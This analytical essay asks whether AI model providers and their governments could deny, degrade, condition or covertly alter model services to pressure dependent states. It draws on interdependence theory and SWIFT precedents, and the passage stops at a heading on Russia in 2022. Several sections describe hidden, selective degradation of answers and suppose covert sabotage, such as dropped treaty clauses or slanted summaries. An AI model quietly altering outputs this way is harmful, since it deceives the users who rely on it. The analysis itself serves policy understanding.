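# AI Model Providers as Geopolitical Chokepoints: Could Model Behavior Be Altered to Pressure Dependent States, and What Would Reveal It?

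## How AI models are supplied and where their behavior can be changed

In most countries, ministries, banks and hospitals use AI models that foreign companies, mainly in the United States and China, train and usually run. When an official asks such a model to translate a treaty, the text goes to computers under foreign control, and a foreign company could withhold or alter the translation. A model's provider is the company that trains it or runs it for customers, and a dependent state is a country whose government or economy relies on models controlled from abroad.

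A chokepoint is a point in a network that many must pass through and that one actor can close or restrict. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, found four in the AI market: computing resources, data, access to models, and the channels through which products reach customers. Corrigan worried that large technology firms could use them to keep out smaller competitors. The same control becomes a foreign policy matter when the customer is a state and the company answers to another government.

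### The parts of a model service

The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines an AI model as a component of an information system that implements AI technology. In a language model, this component is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The output depends on the weights, the input text, and a few settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers, so anyone who can change one of these can change the output.

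Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to change a model's weights, system prompt, safety classifiers and routing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it alters the weights. Quantization cuts costs by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at four bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's text, typically hidden from the user. Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen requests or answers for restricted subjects, and routing sends a request to one of several models.

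Customers mostly reach all this through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets their software send and receive text without giving them the model's weights. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, counted 95 notable models released in 2025. The most common form of release was through an API, which accounted for 45 of them. A hosted model runs on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. An open-weight model has weights that outsiders can download and run on their own machines.

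### The path of one request

Suppose an official in a trade ministry asks a hosted model to summarize a draft tariff agreement. The request may first pass through a reseller or a local software firm, which picks the model and adds a system prompt before forwarding it. That firm could substitute a cheaper model or add an instruction for this one client, and the ministry would see only the answer.

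A reseller also gives the ministry some protection by hiding it from the provider, which cannot single out a customer it does not recognize, but this protection is unreliable. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from the American company Anthropic, describes Chinese AI companies reaching its model, Claude, through resellers. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic still attributed the traffic to three firms, using network addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and traced some accounts to individual researchers at one of them, DeepSeek.

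Software at the provider's gateway checks the customer's account. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which cover the company's most restricted models, both access and model behavior depend on the approved organization and project, and the same model name can lead to different models depending on the customer's approval. OpenAI can also suspend a single user or an entire organization. A suspended customer gets an error code, but redirecting a model name to a different model need not leave any trace. OpenAI sorts these customers by their standing in a security program, and it could use the same machinery to sort them by country.

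Providers can also change behavior through classifiers and routing, which act on the subject of a request as well as its sender. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable 5 and 5.1 models and sends many questions about hacking or biology to a different model, with a visible notice. Providers choose whether to show such a notice. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it rerouted some users before it had built any notification; a participant in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted the company's plan to add one.

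The provider may then add its own instructions and settings, especially in finished products such as chat and coding tools. Customers who connect through the API write more of this layer themselves. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the causes were a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt line that capped the length of replies. That line lowered two models' scores on one evaluation by 3%, although weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, and the company's own tests at first failed to reproduce the problem. Anthropic says it never degrades its models on purpose. But to a dependent state, a deliberate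 change of the same size, aimed at one group of customers, would have looked much the same, and even Anthropic, with full access to the system, needed weeks to explain an accidental one.

The text then reaches the weights. The developer can replace them with a fine-tuned or quantized version, either everywhere or only on the servers that handle certain customers, and the answer need not reveal the change. Other companies often own the servers. *AI Chip Owners*, from the research group Epoch AI, notes that OpenAI runs mostly on computers owned by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on those of Amazon and Google. The big cloud companies also sell these developers' models through their own APIs, so a ministry's contract may be with the cloud host alone. A host can cut off a customer or slow down the service. Because the weights are on its machines, it could in principle also run something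 different from what the developer delivered, though contracts and security measures are obstacles to this.

A classifier may stop the answer on its way back, sometimes halfway through. The ministry receives the text and a label, written by the provider, naming the model. It can observe refusals, errors, delays and wording, but not which instructions, settings or weights produced them.

A government can act at any of these steps by giving orders to a company it has power over. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists such compelled cooperation among the security reasons states want their own AI. Governments have already begun to manage access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and *AI's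 new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described both Washington and Beijing as tightening control over the most advanced systems. Both reports concern who gets a model and when, and neither is evidence that a government has ordered a change in a model's output for a particular country.

### Four kinds of interference

Denial means cutting off a customer's access to a model, which the customer always notices. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and the company disabled both worldwide.

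Degradation lowers the quality, speed or limits of a service that stays available. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, reported that a bug had worsened a small percentage of one model's answers from August 5 to September 4, 2025. The service kept running, and the company called the problem an accident. It is included here only to show what degradation looks like.

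Conditioning makes access or quality depend on who the user is or on what the user's state does. Anthropic, citing national security, offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A provider can also vary a model's outputs instead of refusing access, as OpenAI does when it gives verified security professionals different outputs from the ones other users get from the same model. Such rules are usually public. To work as leverage, they would have to be known at least to the state under pressure, because a threat can't influence a state that doesn't know about it.

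Covert alteration means changing what a model says or does without telling the user. The clearest example is in the system card for Fable 5, a technical document published with the model, where Anthropic announced safeguards against requests for help in building advanced language models. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*). They would make answers less useful by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying minor fine-tuning. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users objected so strongly that Anthropic soon began openly downgrading these requests to a weaker model instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

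The Fable 5 safeguards selected requests by subject and did not target any country. They still show that hidden, selective reductions in quality are technically possible, because a leading provider had built one and was ready to use it on a commercial product. A targeted change is any degradation or alteration that affects only some users, countries or subjects. At 0.03% of traffic, such a change would be very hard to find without already knowing which subject to ask about. Outsiders learned of this one because Anthropic disclosed it.

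### Hosted, in-country and local models

A dependent state has some choice over how much of the supply path is under foreign control. Under the usual arrangement, a hosted model in a foreign data center, nearly all of it is. The state can instead have the hosted model run inside the country or region. Froman, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, points to Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which has a European board and staff and operates only on European soil, and suggests that this may be as close as US allies come to digital sovereignty. Such an arrangement makes a foreign order harder to carry out, because local employees would have to obey it, but the provider still controls licenses and updates. It can even make targeting simpler, because when an installation serves a single country, the provider can change the model for that country alone without sorting customers.

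The third option is to download an open-weight model and run it on the state's own computers. The developer cannot recall or alter that copy remotely. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says most countries understand sovereignty over models in roughly this way, as the ability to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign firm's API or license terms.

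| | Hosted abroad | Hosted in the country | Open-weight, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Immediate, by closing the account | Possible where the provider controls licenses or access keys | Affects future versions and new chips only |
| Degradation | Possible at any time | Possible through updates and remote settings | Needs access to the state's own systems |
| Conditioning | By account, location or subject | By installation | Through license terms at release |
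| Covert alteration | Possible from one request to the next | Possible with each update | Possible only before the download, in the weights themselves |

The bottom-right entry is the weak point of local models. Downloaded weights retain whatever the developer trained into them, wanted or not. But a state can test a frozen copy for as long as it likes and use it as a fixed baseline for comparison with a hosted service.

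The other difficulty is the cost of running a large model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 5.6 terabytes of memory, so running the model requires a cluster of expensive machines. Smaller models are easier to host domestically but less capable. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) gives the example of Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch. Apertus performs well below the best models, but the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with Llama Scout, from the American company Meta.

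### How concentrated the supply is

The most quoted figure is that 90% of the computing power needed for advanced AI is in the United States and China. The CNAS index takes it from a June 2025 publication by Epoch AI. It matches the estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States hosted about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. The figure is therefore older than the CNAS index, and it covers only the supercomputers in one dataset. Froman thinks it probably understates China's capacity.

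A newer estimate of where AI chips went uses customs records and domestic production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that, by this method, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Chinese share is less certain. In April, Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 processors had been smuggled into China, and its middle estimate would make them about a third of the country's total.

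A data center's location is a poor guide to who controls it, because American companies also own data centers abroad and rent them out. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

US and Chinese companies developed virtually all of the top-ranked AI models, according to CNAS, which used the public leaderboard LMArena as it stood in July 2026. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Those counts come from a hand-picked list and include some international collaborations twice. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that the best American model led its Chinese rival by only 2.7% on one measure in March 2026. A dependent state that falls out with one supplier country may therefore find a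 comparable model in the other, but it would then depend on that country.

Efforts to escape dependence on foreign AI providers have so far mostly shifted it to foreign partners, processors and base models. By mid-2026, CNAS had counted 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company, so US companies are disclosed partners in about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that name the model they build on, 14 use Meta's Llama. Chinese models, largely absent before 2025, now appear in six countries. About 40% of model projects train from scratch, partly because governments fear that foreign providers may cut them off, but two-thirds of the resulting models have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

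These figures leave out the most exposed customers. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes government contracts that mainly buy ready-made access to commercial models through an API, so it does not count a ministry like the one in the example above, which simply rents a foreign hosted model.

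## What theories of economic interdependence predict

A ministry that rents a foreign AI model depends on both the provider and its home government, but this dependence does not always give that government political leverage. Economists and political scientists have studied when it does since the 1940s, mostly by looking at oil, grain and bank transfers. Their theories apply only partly to AI, and are much more useful when a government openly withholds a model than when it secretly alters one.

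### From trade shares to vulnerability

The usual starting point is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Hirschman argued that a government gains influence over a trading partner from its ability to interrupt their trade, and gains most when the interruption would hurt the partner far more than itself. He advised small countries to avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power. He also introduced an index of how concentrated a country's trade is, a forerunner of the one competition authorities now use to measure market concentration. He returned to the asymmetry more critically in *Beyond asymmetry* (2009), an essay first printed in 1978.

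Trade shares can mislead, though, because they don't show how hard an import is to replace. *Interdependence in World Politics* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), a chapter first published in 1977, distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly an outside change hurts a country before it adjusts its policies, and vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adjusted them. If two countries each import 35% of their oil, they may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but the one that cannot switch to domestic sources at moderate cost is more vulnerable. The United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, but Keohane and Nye argued that this figure meant little unless one also knew how much time and money it would take to find a substitute.

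Their best example is the grain trade between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1972 to 1975. Soviet purchases drove up American grain prices, so the American economy was highly sensitive to them. But the United States could store the grain or give it away as food aid, while the Soviet Union's main alternative to buying it was to slaughter livestock and cut meat consumption. The United States therefore had the leverage, as long as the American farmers and traders who profited from the sales did not take control of the policy.

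Suppose a provider closes the account of a ministry that uses its model to translate treaties. The ministry's sensitivity is the immediate disruption to its work. Its vulnerability is what it still loses after moving to another provider, or to an open-weight model on its own machines, and paying for testing and security approval. The move may take days if the ministry used the model through an ordinary API, but much longer if the provider fine-tuned a hosted model on years of the ministry's files, because the customized version would probably stay with the provider. The American and Chinese shares of the world's computing power are a poor guide to this vulnerability.

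Keohane and Nye expected that attempts to exploit a state's sensitivity would fail if its underlying vulnerability was low. For AI, this suggests that a sudden cutoff gives the most leverage over a short period, such as the last week of a trade negotiation, when the target has no time to switch providers.

### Hubs, and who can command them

Keohane and Nye wrote mainly about pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, studied networks in which many countries pass money or information through a few hubs. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. A service often becomes more valuable as more people join it, and the firms at the center learn faster because they see more. Private companies build these networks for efficiency, but the networks also give a tool to governments with power over the hubs.

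A government can use a hub in two ways. It can read what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They argue that for either use, the government needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions, including laws, agencies and political norms, that allow it to use that authority.

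The second condition explains why their two cases differ. In finance, the United States and Europe together had the authority and the institutions, and used them in 2012 to have Iranian banks expelled from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments. On the internet, the United States had authority over the dominant companies and used it for large-scale surveillance, but it had no comparable means of making them exclude other countries. Several administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests better.

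An AI model may not be a hub in this sense. Farrell and Newman exclude markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, such as oil. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a ministry gains little when other ministries use the same language model, so the pressure to converge on a single model is weaker. That pressure is stronger for the data centers that run the models, where scale matters a great deal, and Farrell and Newman counted cloud companies among the central hubs in 2019. Several competing companies also amount to one hub if a single government can command them all. A ministry that divides its work among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is protected against a decision by any one of them but is still exposed to a decision by the US government.

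The United States clearly meets the first condition, since the leading American developers and the cloud companies that run their models are all within reach of American law. Its position on the second has changed since 2019. The order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to disable two models shows that Washington now has a way to close access to AI and is willing to use it. Its surveillance power is older. Under PRISM, which Edward Snowden's leaks exposed in 2013, the government could compel technology companies to produce records on non-Americans. Requests to a hosted model are plausibly records of this kind, and a trade ministry's requests would show which clauses of a draft agreement worry it.

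Covert alteration is a harder case because the authority to stop a service or demand records does not obviously include the authority to make a company degrade its model's answers for one customer. The company's engineers would also have to build the change and keep it secret. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could monitor the internet long before it could cut off access to it, so a government's ability to use one tool is weak evidence that it can use another.

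China, by contrast, has ample power over its companies but mostly lacks the hub, since only a handful of other governments build on Chinese models so far. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to assist state intelligence work. Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, and a copy that another government runs on its own servers is outside Beijing's jurisdiction. But for a model that a Chinese company hosts, both of Farrell and Newman's conditions hold, much as they do for an American one.

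This could change if Chinese companies supply more of the underlying equipment. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster, 2021) reviews a volume of essays on weaponized interdependence in which Adam Segal considers whether 5G equipment from Huawei and ZTE might give China both effects in telecommunications. The same reasoning would apply to data centers that Chinese companies build and operate abroad.

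### What a cutoff costs

Economists have since put these ideas into a form that allows calculation. Maggiori (2026) describes geoeconomics as the use of existing financial and trade relationships by hegemonic countries to reach geopolitical and economic goals. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the hegemon is simply the country that can make threats. It offers a foreign company a choice between meeting its demands and keeping access to its goods, or refusing and losing them. The company refuses if the demands would cost it more than the loss of access. So the hegemon's power over the company is the gap between the two outcomes:

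power = log(profit with access) − log(profit without access)

This gap is an upper limit on what the hegemon can ask for. It is calculated after companies have rearranged their purchases in response to the cutoff, so it is closer to Keohane and Nye's concept of vulnerability than to their sensitivity. A country that fears coercion will try to raise the profit it would earn without access by supporting alternatives. The hegemon wants to keep that profit low, so it may demand that its customers stop using those alternatives, or it may subsidize its own exports to keep foreign rivals from growing.

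The size of the gap depends largely on how well other suppliers can fill in. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is high when buyers can easily swap one supplier for another. Clayton and colleagues use a standard description of demand in which σ is constant. If suppliers that receive a share s of a buyer's spending disappear, the cost of getting the same value from the rest rises by the factor

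(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

With constant elasticity, a bundle's cost index raised to the power 1 − σ is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Removing suppliers with a combined share s leaves a fraction 1 − s of the sum. Raising that fraction to the power 1/(1 − σ) converts it back to a cost and gives the factor above.

The table applies the formula to illustrative shares and three elasticities, none of which is an estimate for AI. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for finance and 6 for goods, and 3 is an arbitrary value in between.

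| Share of spending lost | σ = 1.78 (finance) | σ = 3 | σ = 6 (goods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.43 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 7.87 | 2.24 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 19.1 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 99% | 367 | 10.0 | 2.51 |

If a country buys 90% of its AI services from American companies and loses them all, its costs more than triple when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 3, but rise by only 58% when σ is 6. Better substitutes therefore remove most of the leverage, even though the market share is the same. As σ gets very large, the cost multiplier approaches 1, so a cutoff barely raises costs.

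A hegemon's power also rises faster than its market share. At the elasticity for finance, a cutoff by a hegemon that controls 90% of supply raises costs to 19 times their original level, compared with 8 times if it controls 80%. This is why Clayton and colleagues think a second supplier with a tenth of the market can free a small or medium-sized country from much of the pressure without making it dependent on that supplier.

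The factor overstates the damage to a whole economy because it covers only the foreign part of one kind of purchase. The paper's full formula also accounts for the size of the sector and the domestic alternatives. Suppose AI services are 1% of what companies spend, all of it goes abroad, and the hegemon controls 90% of the foreign supply. With σ = 3 and the paper's setting for returns to scale, a cutoff reduces companies' profits by about 4.5%. If half the spending already goes to domestic suppliers, which the paper assumes are only moderately good substitutes, the loss drops to about 2%. Profits are only about a fifth of national income in this setup. These inputs are invented, and a sector's share of spending may badly understate its importance if hospitals and tax offices can't work without it.

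The right elasticity for AI is unknown. Clayton and colleagues use data from 2019 and group everything outside finance into a single category. The best American and Chinese models have come very close on some measures, and switching from one API to another can be easy, which suggests a high value. Customized models, security approvals and small languages suggest a lower one. Politics also matters, because a government that bans Chinese models on security grounds is left with mostly American ones, which gives Washington more leverage over it than the market alone would.

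Visible degradation has the same limit as denial. Customers leave once the slowed or weakened service is worse than the next best one, so a provider can openly worsen its model only until it is about as good as the best rival.

A hegemon doesn't have to rely on AI alone, however. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that its power comes from coordinating threats across otherwise unrelated economic relationships. A state that can replace an American language model in a month may have no replacement for American chips or for payments in dollars. If Washington threatens to cut off all three together, having a good substitute for the model helps that state much less.

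### Coercion, sabotage and influence

All of this assumes that the target knows about the threat. Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) distinguished between taking something by force and making someone hand it over. The second gives the target a choice, so the target must know what the other side wants and what will happen if it refuses. It also needs an assurance that the harm will stop if it gives in, because otherwise it has no reason to comply.

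Denial fits this description well, because a diplomat can tell the ministry why its account is closed, and the ministry can see that the other side has kept its word when the account reopens. Covert alteration does not fit, because a government won't change its tariffs to get better translations if it doesn't know they have got worse.

Hidden changes to a model can also serve sabotage or influence, rather than coercion. Sabotage damages the target's work without any demand attached. If a model occasionally dropped a condition from a translated treaty, the ministry might lose weeks or sign a bad agreement. Influence changes what the target's officials believe or decide, for instance through summaries that make a particular concession look customary. Sabotage and influence both depend on the target not knowing about the change. Coercion requires the target to know, so one operation can rarely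 combine it with either of the others.

An intermediate option is for a government to have a service degraded, deny it, and have an envoy remark that technical problems tend to clear up when relations improve. This makes retaliation harder to justify and lets the government back down without embarrassment. But the target has to connect the fault with the hint, and hosted models have many ordinary faults, like the ones in Claude Code. If the hint is clear enough to rule out an accident, the target can also repeat it to other customers.

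The bigger problem is the assurance that the model will be restored. A ministry that could not detect the change when it began cannot tell whether it has ended, so it has little reason to trust that promise. The coercer would therefore have some interest in the target having good tests, even though those tests would make sabotage harder to hide.

A provider's ability to interfere might affect a dependent state even if the provider never uses it. That ability has been public knowledge since Anthropic described the hidden safeguards in Fable 5. As a result, a dependent state may become more cautious in a dispute, blame a foreign power for an accidental bug, or start looking for another supplier.

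Substitutes don't protect against a change that nobody notices, because customers switch only when they see a reason to. The calculations above are therefore of little use for assessing sabotage or influence. A country with three excellent alternatives is hard to coerce, but a provider could still mislead it easily. The risk of discovery limits hidden changes, and that risk grows with the number of people inside the company who would have to know.

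The panopticon effect also gives a government a reason not to alter a model's answers. As long as a ministry uses the model, it sends its drafts and questions to the provider, and a government with the right legal powers might read them. If interference drove the ministry away, the government would lose that information. A government that already has access to the requests may therefore do better to leave the answers alone, and a test of the model's outputs would then find nothing wrong.

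Coercion leaves evidence outside the model, such as a demand or a service that recovers after a concession. If quality measurably drops for one country's users but no one has made a demand, the cause could be sabotage, cost-cutting or a bug. Tests of the model alone can show that it has changed, but not that a government is using the change to extract a concession.

### Overuse, resistance and counter-leverage

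Many scholars doubt that a government can use such leverage often, since each use gives its targets a reason to reduce their dependence. Farrell and Newman noted that the American decision to cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers appeared to have made Beijing seriously rethink its use of foreign chips. Stuster cites the historian Harold James, who argues that overuse has replaced overextension as the main threat to hegemony.

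In the simplest model from Clayton and colleagues, countries that expect coercion subsidize their own alternatives and restrict the hegemon's service as far as they can, until nobody uses it. Each country ends up worse off than if there were no coercion and no defenses against it, and the hegemon has no one left to threaten. The hegemon does better if it commits in advance to demand less, for example through an international organization, because other countries then stay in its network. On this view, a believable American promise not to interfere with AI services would increase American power.

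The record in finance gives some reason to doubt James's argument. Russia and China have had limited success with alternative payment channels, and when Europe set up its own channel for trade with Iran, many European companies left Iran anyway. Stuster adds that the ability to shut others out should push them to look for alternatives even if it is never used. If so, the hegemon gains less from restraint than James supposes.

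Farrell and Newman's *The Enshittification of American Power* (2025) offers a bleaker reason why targets stay. It borrows the writer Cory Doctorow's term for how online platforms attract users with generous promises, then exploit them once leaving has become too difficult. It argues that the dollar, satellite networks and advanced weapons are similar platforms. Farrell's newsletter essay *The enshittification of American hegemony* describes the Trump administration as making the same bet as Google and Facebook, that users will put up with a worse product because they have nowhere else to go. If that bet is right, allies would tolerate gradual degradation where they might have revolted against an outright cutoff.

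For AI models this bet looks riskier than for fighter jets. An air force needs decades to replace its aircraft, while a ministry can keep a second-rate open-weight model on its own computers at a tolerable cost and switch to it in an emergency. The argument against overuse is therefore probably stronger for models than for SWIFT, though not for chips and data centers, where most countries still have few alternatives. The argument is also weaker for hidden interference. A covert change does the hegemon no harm until someone finds it, but a single confirmed case would frighten customers in every country, including those it did not affect. Better detection would increase the expected harm to the hegemon.

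Companies may resist too, because a provider that sells worldwide could lose a great deal if foreign customers see it as an arm of the state. Farrell and Newman warned in April 2025 that Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI were risking their access to foreign markets by getting close to Donald Trump, according to an excerpt in RealClearWorld's *Henry Farrell & Abraham Newman*. But commercial interest is a limited safeguard. SWIFT refused official requests for its data for much of the 1990s, then gave way after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A company can refuse a request and challenge an order in court, but it may have to obey the order while the case is pending.

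A hegemon can also pressure companies in the target country. According to *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), companies can be better targets than their government because each gives less weight to how its compliance affects everyone else. For example, Washington could tell banks in another country to drop Chinese models if they wanted to keep American ones. Each bank would weigh its own costs and might well agree. If all of them did, the Chinese suppliers would leave, and the country would lose the alternative that protected it.

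Finally, the target may retaliate. Keohane and Nye warned that states under economic pressure develop counterstrategies, some of them military. For example, when the United States exploited Japan's need for imports with an embargo in 1940–41, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The weaker side also often cares more about the outcome and is more willing to suffer for it, and it may be more united than a large country with many competing interests. Comparing what each side would lose from a cutoff therefore gives only a first estimate of who would win the dispute.

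Some dependent states have chokepoints of their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including those that American providers use to train their models. In 2025 China answered American pressure by restricting exports of rare earths, and Washington relaxed some of its own export controls to restore the supply. Farrell and Newman discussed this episode that year in *The Weaponized World Economy*, but this kind of balance does not reassure them. Farrell introduces their November 2026 essay with Yeling Tan, *The Chokepoint Trap*, in *Public Writing*, a collection of shorter pieces. The essay warns that the search for economic security will end in calamity, now that policymakers who used to ignore chokepoints struggle to consider anything else.

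Most countries that rent foreign models have nothing like ASML or rare earths to bargain with. A group of them could threaten to move their contracts together, but a small state acting alone has little to offer or withhold. Its main protection against open pressure is a second supplier under a different government or a local model it has already tested.

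## Financial precedents: SWIFT as a source of surveillance and exclusion

A bank that loses access to SWIFT has no comparable network to join, and governments have exploited this dependence for surveillance and exclusion. The United States secretly searched SWIFT's records for years, and American and European pressure later led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian and Russian banks. Dependence on a single AI model is weaker, since a ministry that loses one can usually rent another.

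SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries payment messages. If a Turkish importer owes a German manufacturer €100,000, the importer's bank sends a message identifying both parties, their banks and the amount. The money moves separately, when banks adjust the accounts they hold with one another or use a settlement system such as TARGET2, which the euro area's central banks ran until 2023.

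### A Belgian cooperative within American reach

In the early 1970s, the First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, was developing its own messaging system, and rival banks on both sides of the Atlantic worried about having to rely on it. According to Farrell and Newman, a group of them founded SWIFT in 1973 as an alternative and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. The European Commission ruled in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to admit more users, which made more banks dependent on it. By 2016, it linked some 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

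SWIFT says it is a cooperative owned by about 2,400 financial institutions, which elect its 25 directors. The central banks of the G-10 countries, including the US Federal Reserve, oversee it, led by the National Bank of Belgium. They focus on security and reliability, and their authority rests on memoranda of understanding, as the Belgian bank's head of oversight explains in Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*. The overseers want Belgium to put parts of the arrangement into law. In June 2026, SWIFT's shareholders approved the members of a new supervisory board, subject to regulatory approval in October.

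Since 2012, a wider forum has included the central banks of China, Russia and other large economies in these discussions. Russia's seat did not protect it in 2022, because the forum shares information and has no authority over sanctions.

The United States had two means of influence over SWIFT, although it does not control it through its owners or overseers. SWIFT kept a copy of its records at a data center in Virginia, where American subpoenas applied, and the US government could threaten sanctions against SWIFT, a cooperative whose members needed to do business in dollars.

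### Reading the messages

Governments wanted SWIFT's data well before they thought of excluding anyone from the network. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone operator and that investigators should go to the banks.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could compel SWIFT to hand over data, and SWIFT's copy of the data in Virginia made refusal difficult. The Treasury used the records to trace links between terrorism suspects, in what became the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. SWIFT cooperated in secret until the *New York Times* revealed the program in June 2006. For almost five years, banks around the world had used a messaging system that the US government could search, and they could not have detected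 this from the messages themselves.

Law did much to make this possible. *Constructing a global panopticon* (Heath, 2025) identifies four legal processes that prepared SWIFT for surveillance. One of them is legibility. In 2006 and 2007, for example, international rules against terrorist financing led SWIFT to change its message formats to include more information about the person ordering a payment.

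At the end of 2009 SWIFT began keeping messages between European customers only in Europe. A subpoena served in Virginia could not reach them there, so Washington needed the EU's consent to obtain them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010, and a revised one took effect that August. European governments had their own reason to accept it, since the Treasury shared what it found. The program produced 70,991 leads for EU states and Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2016 to 2018, compared with 8,998 in the previous reporting period, according to EU Reporter. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* reports more than 58,000 for 2019 to 2021, though these counts do not measure how many leads were useful.

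According to a review document from the Council of the EU, Article 13 of the agreement requires regular joint reviews in which inspectors check a representative random sample of the Treasury's searches. A bank could not check the searches itself, because a search leaves the message unchanged.

### Iran, 2012 and 2018

The first exclusion began with a pressure campaign. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a group founded by prominent American policymakers, wrote to SWIFT accusing it of helping Iran pay for its nuclear program. On February 2 the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have allowed the US government to sanction SWIFT. In March the EU adopted Regulation 267/2012, which prohibited messaging services for the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list. As a Belgian company, SWIFT had to disconnect them. Farrell and Newman think the EU probably would not have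 acted without American pressure, and that Washington would have struggled against united European opposition.

Iran's central bank and other major banks lost their connection to SWIFT. The damage is hard to measure, because the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012 and American sanctions pushed other buyers to cut their purchases. The nuclear negotiations give a better idea of how much Iran valued the connection. Its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, treated the return to SWIFT as a top priority. Many of the banks were back on the network in 2016 after the EU removed them from its sanctions list, and Iran could confirm for itself that this part of the deal had been kept.

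SWIFT meanwhile tried to prevent a repetition. When campaigners called for it to disconnect Russia and Israel in 2014, Swift (2014) answered that it would "not make unilateral decisions to disconnect institutions" in response to political pressure. It said that only governments and legislators could impose sanctions and that it would obey European law.

Four years later European law conflicted with American sanctions on Iran. The United States had left the nuclear agreement in May 2018, and its sanctions returned in full on November 5. OFAC (2018), the Treasury's sanctions office, warned messaging providers to stop serving Iran's central bank and certain other Iranian banks, citing section 220 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012, which allows the government to punish those who continue. But the EU still supported the agreement, and its blocking statute forbade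 European companies to comply with the American measures. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks on the day the sanctions returned, according to a Reuters report in Radio Farda's *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access*. SWIFT's statement gave the stability of the global financial system as the reason and did not mention the sanctions.

SWIFT may have been sincere in giving that reason, since American sanctions on it could have disrupted payments everywhere. The explanation also let SWIFT avoid admitting that it had obeyed a foreign law that Europe had told it to ignore. SWIFT still calls the suspension an isolated event. Washington got much the same result as in 2012, this time over European objections.

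### Russia, 2022

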